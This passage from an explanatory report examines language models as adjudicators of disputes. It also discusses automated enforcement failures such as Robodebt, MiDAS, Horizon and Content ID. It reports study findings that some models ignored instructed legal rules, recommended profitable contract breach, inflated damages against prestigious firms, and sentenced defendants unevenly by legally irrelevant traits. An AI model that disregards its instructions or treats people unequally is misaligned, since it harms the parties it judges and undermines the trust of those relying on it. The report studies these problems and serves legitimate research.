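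Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini at 79% and Llama 4 Maverick at 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the law of the shared home every time, including in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required otherwise. GPT-4.1 came out about a year after GPT-4o, so a platform can't assume that a newer model will follow its rules better.

A model that can handle American choice of law should be able to apply the 14-day deadline in the holiday booking, which is much simpler. Deciding whether the no-refund term passes the fairness test in section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act* is more like applying South Dakota's standard. Good judges differ on that question, so a model might give the same answer in every run and some of them would still disagree with it.

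### Following the law or doing justice

A strict adjudicator mainly needs to ignore facts that the law makes irrelevant. Referees in New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal have a harder task, because they must decide on the merits and justice of a case while still taking the law into account.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written cases in which following the rule and doing justice could lead to different results, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

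Only the people balanced the legal rules with justice. When told by Katz and Zamir to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

The first half of this result is not much of a criticism, since a model that ignores sympathy when told to apply the law has arguably done its job. The second half is more of a problem, because mandates that allow for fairness usually also require some attention to the law. If the no-refund term is valid, for example, a model told to do justice might order a refund of the guest's £850 without considering how much weight her agreement to the term should have. A New Zealand referee might order the same refund, but would have to consider the contract first.

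Katz and Zamir tried to make the models less rigid. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, helped somewhat, but they remained far more rigid than people. Those two instructions had not produced a sympathy effect in the war crimes appeal, so whether an instruction works may depend on the kind of case.

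One explanation is that models learn from what judges write. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it seems to have influenced their decisions. If a model were trained on published judgments, its training data would include thousands of legal arguments and hardly any admissions that the judge felt sorry for someone. Posner and Saran call this the "official story" of judging. They also suggest that developers may have trained the models to respect the rule of law. If the first explanation is right, training a model on more judgments won't teach it when judges make exceptions.

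GPT-4o was also less forgiving than people when it was one of the parties. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, people sometimes gave up contractual rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. This matters most for a letting company that uses a model to answer refund requests. An employee might offer the guest in hospital half of the £850 from reletting, but a model that behaved like GPT-4o would probably offer nothing unless the company told it to share the money.

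All these models date from 2024 or 2025. *JusticeAxis* tested newer ones in October 2026, on criminal cases in which judges are legally expected to weigh the circumstances. Its full set has 256 real cases from 18 countries. For each, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that the law didn't support. For 128 of the cases, the researchers then checked which of the three each model's outcome most resembled.

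| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The four highest-scoring models, all commercial, usually reached the court's result. Of their 53 combined misses, 39 were closer to the rigid judgment. The other three models, which anyone can download and run, erred more often in the other direction. GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, so small differences between the best models don't mean much.

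This is the strongest evidence that recent models can take circumstances into account. It doesn't directly contradict Katz and Zamir, because a judge who gives a shorter sentence for good reasons is usually using a power that the statute grants, whereas refunding the guest despite a valid term would mean departing from the contract. The cases were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data, although the researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

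The software around a model also affects its decisions. One system built around Qwen3.8-27B first established each element of the offence, then gave the model lessons from comparable cases. This raised the share of its outcomes closest to the court's from 55% to 85%. A platform that wants a model to weigh fairness might therefore do better to give it worked examples than to tell it to be fair.

### When the law leaves a choice

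If the law doesn't settle a question, two competent models can give opposite answers. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment with Matthew Krzus in which five models advised on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other side would receive full compensation.

Suppose the letting company has let a flat to a guest for £900, and somebody else offers £1,300 for the same week. If the company cancels the first booking, it has to refund the guest's £900 and pay the extra £200 that a similar flat would cost her. It ends up with £1,100, which is £200 more than it would have made by keeping its promise, and she is no worse off financially. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this, because they treat a contract as a choice between performing and paying. Others think the company should keep its promise anyway.

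Across 158,388 decisions, the models split in much the same way. When not instructed to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All of them correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic errors don't explain the split.

Small changes to the contract and the prompt also affected the models' recommendations. When the contract set a price for breach in advance, the models recommended breach an average of 8.9 percentage points more often. People respond to such clauses similarly. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's at 100%.

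Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, the legal software company that issued the working paper. He recommends that lawyers disclose which models they use and check important advice on several systems, and a company like Filevine could profit from such caution. But a 96-point gap is hard to attribute to slanted presentation. The bigger limitation is that advising a client is different from deciding a case. A model that tells a company to break its contract might, as a judge, order that company to pay full compensation.

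Still, an adjudicator faces similar questions. Somebody who sees the no-refund term as a price for cancelling may see no reason to refund anything, while somebody who sees it as protection against an empty flat may want to refund the £850. If a platform changed its model to save money, the outcomes of such cases could change even if the terms and the law stayed the same. Rizner suggests that parties agree in advance on a "model of record". In a consumer contract, the company would write that clause too, and it could test several models and choose the one that gave the fewest refunds.

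Models agree with one another much more when the contract contains clues to the answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and models to predict the missing term. Lay people were right about half the time, roughly twice as often as chance, and the lawyers 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

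Arbel and Hoffman also tested whether the models were just guessing what contracts usually say. When other parts of a contract were rewritten to favour one side, the models' predictions of the missing term shifted in that side's favour. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the specific contract. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but right about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

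This could help with gaps such as the one in the booking terms, which covered cancellation but not a change of dates. But Arbel and Hoffman's test measures how well a model predicts what the contract said, whether or not its terms were fair. In a contract that the letting company wrote alone, the most accurate prediction might be that guests who change their dates also lose everything.

The law also often leaves a choice about how much money to award. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a small study from a New Jersey high school, Liu (2026) asked five models to set compensation in an employment discrimination case. GPT-5's thinking version gave awards between $8 million and $35 million. Its awards were about 1.6 times as high on average when the employer was a prestigious company, although the conduct was the same. The study had only ten valid runs for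 each version of the case, and prestige could reasonably suggest greater wealth, which can matter to some kinds of damages. Even so, GPT-5's perfect record on the car crash clearly doesn't carry over to every legal task.

### Asking the same question twice

A model can change its answer even when nothing in the case has changed, although consistency is supposed to be one of the main advantages of an AI adjudicator. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to pick the winner of invented legal disputes. When given exactly the same question again, the models often changed their answers, some in up to half of the disputes, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness.

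Suppose a model would refund the guest in 70% of runs. If two guests have identical cases, the chance that one wins and the other loses is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The platform could run each case five times and take the majority answer, which would lower this to about 27% if the runs were independent. The results would be more consistent, but they would also be wrong more often if the correct answer was no refund.

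Human judges don't set a very high standard of consistency. When the South Dakota court heard about an accident in Kansas, 16 judges chose Nebraska law and nine chose Kansas law, so two of them picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences varied significantly less. Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among the models than among people.

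Rewording a question can cause more of a problem than repeating it. Posner and Saran report that Jonathan Choi found models highly sensitive to how a researcher phrased the question, and that different models often disagreed. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and out of step with human judgments. Their follow-up, *Prompting from the bench* (2026), argues that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to identify the ordinary meaning of words. Harvard Law School describes experiments by a doctoral student named Chen that also found models less stable than many people assume.

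With an AI adjudicator, a guest's chances might then depend on whether she wrote that she "cancelled late" or "missed the deadline because of an emergency admission". The other side could test different phrasings of its own account before submitting it. But sensitivity to wording seems to depend on the question. When Posner and Saran repeated the car crash experiment and told GPT-5 that it was taking part in research, it still scored 100%. Wording affects a model less when the answer is clear, so the problem is likely to be worst in the disputes where fairness matters most.

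Details that the law makes irrelevant can also affect a decision. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) altered one such detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, in Chinese criminal cases. On average, the models gave a different sentence in more than 15% of cases, even at a temperature of 0. Some of those changes were probably due to the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. But in 14 of the 15 models tested at a temperature of 0, Hu and colleagues found more differences that consistently favoured one group than chance would explain. When the defendant's sex made a difference, for instance, the models generally treated women more leniently.

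Most of the models that Hu and colleagues tested were small or medium-sized and didn't work through a problem step by step before answering, as GPT-5 does. Their sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, which made them too inaccurate for real sentencing. But newer models in the sample were no less biased than older ones, and more accurate models tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the patterns in real judgments more closely. A model that ignores a defendant's remorse may still respond to other legally irrelevant facts.

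### What an answer from a model can prove

Some judges hope to use a model to determine objectively what a word means. A US federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the outcome of the case didn't depend on it.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that inferring a word's ordinary meaning from a model makes judging more objective. Somebody still has to make discretionary decisions to draw that inference, and the instability studies show how much such decisions can matter. Pruss and Allen also argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement about what the law should cover. They add that even if a model described ordinary usage perfectly, nobody has given that usage the authority to decide cases.

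Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise a different objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*: a model can write an opinion as persuasive as a judge's without reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. People usually accept a judge's opinion because it shows how the judge reasoned, but a model's persuasive writing is poor evidence that it reasoned properly. This is also a problem for Volokh's proposed test, in which a panel compares the persuasiveness of opinions written by people and machines.

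Arbel and Hoffman's experiment partly answers this, because they knew what the missing terms said and could check the models' predictions without relying on how convincing they sounded. The car crash in Wyoming also had an answer that anyone could check, but nobody can check in the same way whether the letting company acted "harshly" by keeping the guest's £900 after it had relet the flat. A survey could show that most people would call it harsh, and a model might predict that result correctly. An adjudicator would still have to decide whether harshness in the legal sense requires more, such as an attempt to take advantage of her illness.

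Pruss and Allen's argument is therefore strongest where a mandate uses a word like "harsh" or "fair" without defining it. It is weaker against a model that applies a deadline, or a definition of harshness that a legislature or panel has already chosen. Posner doubts that AI will replace judges and would also leave the closest cases to people. In his April lecture, he said that if a decision comes down to tossing a coin, a human should toss it so that people can argue about the result, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

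## How often automated enforcement gets the entitlement wrong

A language model that follows every rule it is given can still reach the wrong result, because the rules and the record come from someone else and may be wrong. Governments and companies have enforced entitlements automatically for decades, mostly with much simpler software, and some of those systems failed so badly that they led to official reviews. These reviews are the best evidence of how far recorded entitlements can differ from legal ones.

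### Four kinds of error

The holiday booking could go wrong in any of these ways:

- Wrong facts: the platform logs the cancellation in the wrong time zone, so a guest who cancelled in time appears to be late.
- Wrong rule: the terms say 14 days, but the software counts 15. Software that enforces a no-refund term which section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act* has made non-binding belongs here too, since the code leaves out part of the law.
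- Wrong person: the platform cancels the booking of another guest with the same name and keeps her money.
- Correct rule, unjust result: the log is accurate and the term is valid, but the guest was in hospital.

Only the hospital case is an objection to strictness. In the others, the company keeps money the guest already had a legal right to, and a strict adjudicator who knew the facts and the law would make it pay her back. A scandal about false records is therefore a reason to check records, but it is weak evidence on whether an adjudicator should have discretion to be fair. Published error rates seldom separate these kinds, and a single case can involve more than one.

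### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The software took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't give enough information got a debt.

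Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (the real test was more complicated). She correctly reports earning nothing while on the benefit.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
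| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Both records are accurate, and the false debt comes entirely from dividing her annual income by 26. Averaging does no harm to people who earn the same amount all year, but the income of people who move on and off benefits usually varies.

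The error in Robodebt was mainly a wrong rule in the code. Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging income might not fit the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. These findings come from a royal commission, which the federal judge Beach (2026) quotes at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

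According to Beach's judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. In 2020 it agreed to repay the money, and in 2021 a class action settled for about A$112 million. The royal commission later released documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, for which about 125,000 people had registered, as Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most people who had repaid a Robodebt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a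 Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. The settlement has a separate category for those whose debts, when officials recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered. So the A$1.763 billion is the total the government unlawfully demanded, including some money that people did owe.

Schauer's argument from authority counts against Robodebt because Parliament had made benefits depend on actual income, and officials replaced that rule with their own, which used averaged income. A strict adjudicator would have rejected the debts, as Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal did in many cases, but the department continued to use averaging for other recipients.

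### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could record a finding of fraud if they didn't reply. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and an early review found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong. People often quote that figure as the system's error rate, but the review covered only some of the cases. A fuller one followed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty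 and not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then a human investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings and set out to refund $20.8 million, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported.

In most of the reversed cases, though, the person had been overpaid, as MiDAS found, but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Fraud depends on intent, which payroll databases don't record, and MiDAS in effect treated a discrepancy and no reply from the claimant as fraud. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) found that only 13% of the reversed cases led to a refund, partly because the agency had often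 collected nothing towards the penalty.

Other reversals had the same cause as Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

### Horizon and the working computer

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system across its British branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office demanded the money from the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch, and sometimes prosecuted them. Many of the shortfalls didn't exist. Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported total of more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

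The software mainly got facts wrong, but the Post Office also misread its own contracts. In 2019, the High Court ruled that the contracts didn't make subpostmasters automatically liable for every shortfall. So even an accurate record of missing money would not have been enough to determine what they owed.

The courts' treatment of computer evidence made the record hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette recounts that the Law Commission recommended abolishing this rule in 1997, which the Post Office wanted. A common-law presumption took its place. The Ministry of Justice sums it up in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it isn't.

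Subpostmasters could rarely show that the system was faulty, because the evidence was in logs and error reports held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, and defendants didn't know what to ask for. In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption would have prevented those failures.

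A duty to prove that Horizon worked might not have been enough, since a prosecutor who hides evidence of faults can also produce a witness to say the system is reliable. But it would at least have given someone a reason to read the error reports. Under the presumption that the computer was working properly, the Post Office didn't have to investigate before it went to court.

Reform has been slow. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a more demanding test, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the minister chose to act through court rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, pointed out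 that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts would promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. The worry is reasonable because almost every prosecution now includes a phone record or a bank statement. The next amendments, the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, did not change the relevant part of the rules.

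American federal courts have considered a test that would apply to fewer cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published a draft Rule 707, which would hold machine output to the same reliability standard as expert testimony if the output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. In May 2026, the committee held it back for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

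None of the English proposals would directly help the guest with the cancelled booking, because her dispute is civil. Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well. In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch can make their case without access to the system that produced it. If the platform's log showed the guest cancelling four hours late when she had cancelled on time, she would need her own evidence, such as a confirmation email, or an order for the platform to hand over its data, which few people would seek over £850.

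### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID handles far more claims than any court. Rights holders give YouTube copies of their songs and films, and software compares them with every upload. When the software finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and applies the rights holder's chosen policy. In 2024, rights holders chose to profit from the video in over 90% of claims, usually by collecting advertising revenue, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

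A match shows that two recordings sound alike, but the uploader may have a licence, or the law may allow a short extract for criticism. The claimant may also not own the song. Two men in the United States collected about $23 million between 2017 and 2021 by claiming royalties on other people's music, which the software had identified correctly. Both men pleaded guilty.

If an uploader disputes a claim, the rights holder decides first. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the rights holder has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the rights holder doesn't reply, the claim expires. An uploader who loses can appeal, which sends the case back to the rights holder under more formal rules, and the dispute can eventually reach a court.

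Uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims in 2024, and more than 65% of disputes ended in their favour. There were 2.2 billion claims, so uploaders disputed about 12 million and rights holders abandoned about 8 million. In 2025, uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder must sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

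### Why reversal rates mislead

Neither Content ID figure is an error rate, because neither measures how many of the undisputed claims were wrong. A company could still present its error rate as about a third of 1%, the share of claims that uploaders got overturned, and a critic could quote the 65% instead.

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 claims, people dispute 1% of them, and 65% of the disputes succeed. That gives 6,500 known errors. The total number of errors depends almost entirely on the error rate among the 990,000 undisputed claims, which is unknown.

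| Share of undisputed claims that are wrong | Hidden errors | Total errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 6,500 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 16,400 |
| 5% | 49,500 | 56,000 |
| 20% | 198,000 | 204,500 |

At 5%, the true total is 56,000, more than eight times the number that disputes reveal. (This assumes that every successful dispute exposed a real error and every failed one was groundless, which is generous to the process.)

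In Michigan, much more than 20% of the fraud findings against people who didn't appeal were wrong. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, so they could have corrected at most that many wrong findings. The review of people who hadn't appealed reversed 44,000.

The errors that disputes reveal are also one-sided, because people seldom complain about getting too much. It took an auditor to find the more than $245 million that the same Michigan agency paid on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022 (Michigan Public, *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023).

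A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. A rights holder may let a claim expire because the video earned too little to make the claim worth defending. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions in a single Act because examining each case would have taken years. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen money.

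The European Union's Digital Services Act has created a new source of these figures. Anyone who disagrees with a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account can take it to a certified out-of-court body. The platform normally pays the fee, and users pay little or nothing. The European Commission has reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first 1,500 or so cases, but that figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform hadn't handed over the disputed content.

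These results show that independent reviewers often disagree with platforms about contested decisions. They can't show how many of the platforms' other decisions were wrong, since almost nobody uses the bodies and those who do presumably feel strongly about their case. The rulings don't bind the platforms, so a user can win and still not get the post back.

A platform could get a much better estimate than any of these figures by checking a random sample of its AI adjudicator's unflagged cases. If 50 of 1,000 sampled undisputed decisions were wrong, the error rate for all undisputed decisions would probably be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

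### When silence decides

Hidden errors matter more when a system treats silence as agreement. Each of these systems gives somebody a deadline to respond, and the choice of who has to respond often settles the case:

| System | Who has to respond | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefit recipient | The averaged figure becomes a debt |
| MiDAS | Benefit claimant | The discrepancy becomes fraud |
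| Money claim in an English court | Defendant | The claimant can get a default judgment |
| Content ID, after a match | Uploader | The claim stands |
| Content ID, after a dispute | Rights holder | The claim expires |

A default judgment has the greatest effect because it changes the legal entitlement as well as the record. Once a court enters judgment, someone who never owed £900 owes it unless a judge sets the judgment aside.

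Default judgment is the usual outcome of a debt claim. Around nine in ten county court judgments in England and Wales are default judgments. In the American courts with available data, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits over roughly a decade ended in default judgment, according to *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts*, a 2020 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts.

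It is much harder to establish how many of those claims were well founded, because the court enters the judgment without checking. Most of the defendants probably owed something, since people who know they owe money have little reason to spend a day in court, and creditors don't usually sue without a reason. But people also fail to respond because the papers went to an old address, or because they are ill, frightened or unable to understand the form.

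The best figures come from the US Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study, *The Structure and Practices of the Debt Buying Industry*. Debt buyers purchase unpaid debts cheaply from banks and try to collect them, often with little more than a spreadsheet of names and balances. Consumers disputed 3.2% of the debts that buyers tried to collect themselves, and the buyers verified only about half of those, leaving about 1.6% both disputed and unverified. An unverified debt may still be real, since the bank may have lost the paperwork. But as with Content ID, nobody had checked the debts that consumers didn't dispute, and a debt buyer who sued over one could win by default with the same spreadsheet.

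The Content ID rule on expired claims is a useful model for platforms, because the larger and better-organised party loses if it doesn't respond. When a guest objects to a cancellation charge, a booking platform could give the letting company 30 days to confirm whether it had relet the flat, and refund the guest if the company didn't answer. The company handles hundreds of bookings and has the calendar in front of it, so it could reply easily, while the guest in hospital might not see a message for a fortnight.

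### Compared with people

Human officials also make many mistakes, so an error rate for software means little without the error rate of the people it replaced. Such comparisons are rare. The closest is Michigan's review, in which 85% of the computer's findings were reversed, compared with 44% of those an investigator had also examined.

The comparison is imperfect. MiDAS started every case and referred some to investigators, perhaps because those cases were more serious or had more evidence, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The agency was also reviewing its own work under pressure from the press, the courts and a congressman. Still, a gap of 41 percentage points is large, and the investigators probably contributed to it.

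The 44% matters as much as the gap because a person had reviewed each of these fraud accusations and let it stand, yet almost half were overturned on another review. An investigator who starts from a computer's finding of fraud may only check whether the numbers support it. The same weakness is starker in the Horizon cases, where people were convicted over money that wasn't missing even though human investigators, prosecutors, juries and judges had been involved. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator relies on a human to catch bad drafts, and these cases are a reason to want evidence that the human catches them.

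Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims that rights holders made by hand, more than twice the rate for automated claims. TorrentFreak takes this to mean that human intervention triggers more complaints. But rights holders presumably make claims by hand when the software has found no match, and those cases would be harder to judge.

A stronger defence of automation is that its mistakes can be easier to find and undo. When a hundred clerks each misjudge cases in their own way, an auditor has no pattern to look for. Robodebt applied the same formula to everybody, so one legal conclusion covered hundreds of thousands of debts, and government records showed whom to repay. Michigan could likewise review every fraud finding from a two-year period.

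Uniform software also makes mistakes in bulk. Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its height, the scheme sent out about that many notices a week. The tribunal identified the fault in case after case, years before the scheme ended. But bulk correction depends on someone with authority wanting to correct the error, and the package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

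### What carries over to language models

None of these cases involved a language model, except perhaps some of the moderation decisions that reach the EU's bodies. Robodebt did arithmetic on two databases, Horizon kept accounts, Content ID compares recordings, and the smart contracts that lost the most money ran on ordinary code. The error rates of these systems therefore can't predict those of an AI adjudicator.

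The causes of these errors apply to AI adjudicators better than the error rates do. A model told to average people's income would probably do so without error. GPT-5's perfect score on the car crash case measured how it applied the law to agreed facts, but most of the people in this section lost because the facts were false or because officials had chosen the wrong rule. A deadline that puts people in debt for not responding would do the same harm whatever software enforced it.

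Language models could avoid some of these errors. One that could read payslips might detect that a woman had worked for only half the year, and one that read the guest's confirmation email might detect that the platform's log was in a different time zone. This would help only if the designers let the model use such evidence to correct the record, instead of instructing it to treat the record as final.

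Mistakes could become harder to correct in bulk. An auditor can find every debt that relied on averaging by searching for the formula, but if a model sometimes misreads letters from people who write poor English, its mistakes will be scattered through thousands of decisions that each look reasonable. A platform could rerun the old cases on a better model and review the decisions that change, which is far cheaper than paying people to reread every case. But the new model's answers would need checking too, and some decisions would change only because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

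The English presumption fits language models especially badly. It at least made sense to ask whether Horizon was working properly, because an accounting system that adds up wrongly has a fault. A language model can run as its developers intended and still invent a cancellation date, so proof that it was working would be very weak evidence of whether the guest had cancelled late.

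## When people accept a machine's decision and when the law requires a human

A common response to the risk of machine error is to have a human make the decision, or at least approve it. Many people think such decisions are fairer, and some laws require them, but neither fact shows that human involvement improves the result.

### What people say about robot judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested these attitudes in two experiments. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read about a man who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. In some versions, the man had a hearing, where he spoke to the judge or to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. In some, anyone could retrace the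 reasoning on a flowchart. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was widest for sentencing, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. The refund case had the lowest scores whether a human or the algorithm decided it, perhaps because the seller's terms had forced John into arbitration.

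A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than a human judge. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and clear reasoning by 0.30, and neither effect differed detectably between human and machine judges. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither, but a human who offered both would still have received a higher rating. So the finding is more useful to a platform whose staff skim the file than to a court that already hears people and gives reasons.

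Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap each cause explained. About 29% came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, and 27% from a belief that it was less thorough. Only 2% came from a sense that John had less chance to put his case. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions they couldn't test with this experiment. If the estimates are roughly right, a platform would gain more trust by publishing good accuracy figures than by giving its software a sympathetic manner.

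But in the camera case, both sides agreed that John should get a refund if the camera was damaged, and they argued only about whether the lens had a smudge that discoloured his photographs. Neither side asked for an exception, whereas the guest with the cancelled booking admits that she missed the deadline and wants the adjudicator to excuse it.

### Rules, discretion and leniency

A survey in Kenya came closer to her problem. In *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,246 people, matched to the country's population by age, gender and region. Each read four cases in which a court relied on legal research by a person or a computer program. In one, a man rode a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule meant to protect shoppers banned such taxis there. The court either applied the words of the rule and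 found he had broken it, or followed its purpose and cleared him.

Participants rated the legitimacy of the decisions at 3.49 out of 5 when a program had done the research and 3.51 when a person had. On average, they slightly preferred decisions that followed a rule's purpose (3.59) to those that followed its words (3.40), but the preference varied by case. They rated decisions that followed the purpose about 0.8 points higher when the rule banned sleeping in a train station or entering government buildings in swimwear. They rated literal decisions 0.3 points higher in the mall case and 0.55 points higher in a case about driving without a licence. A designer therefore can't appeal to a general public preference for strictness or leniency. A human court made every decision in the survey, so the results concern software as a research assistant.

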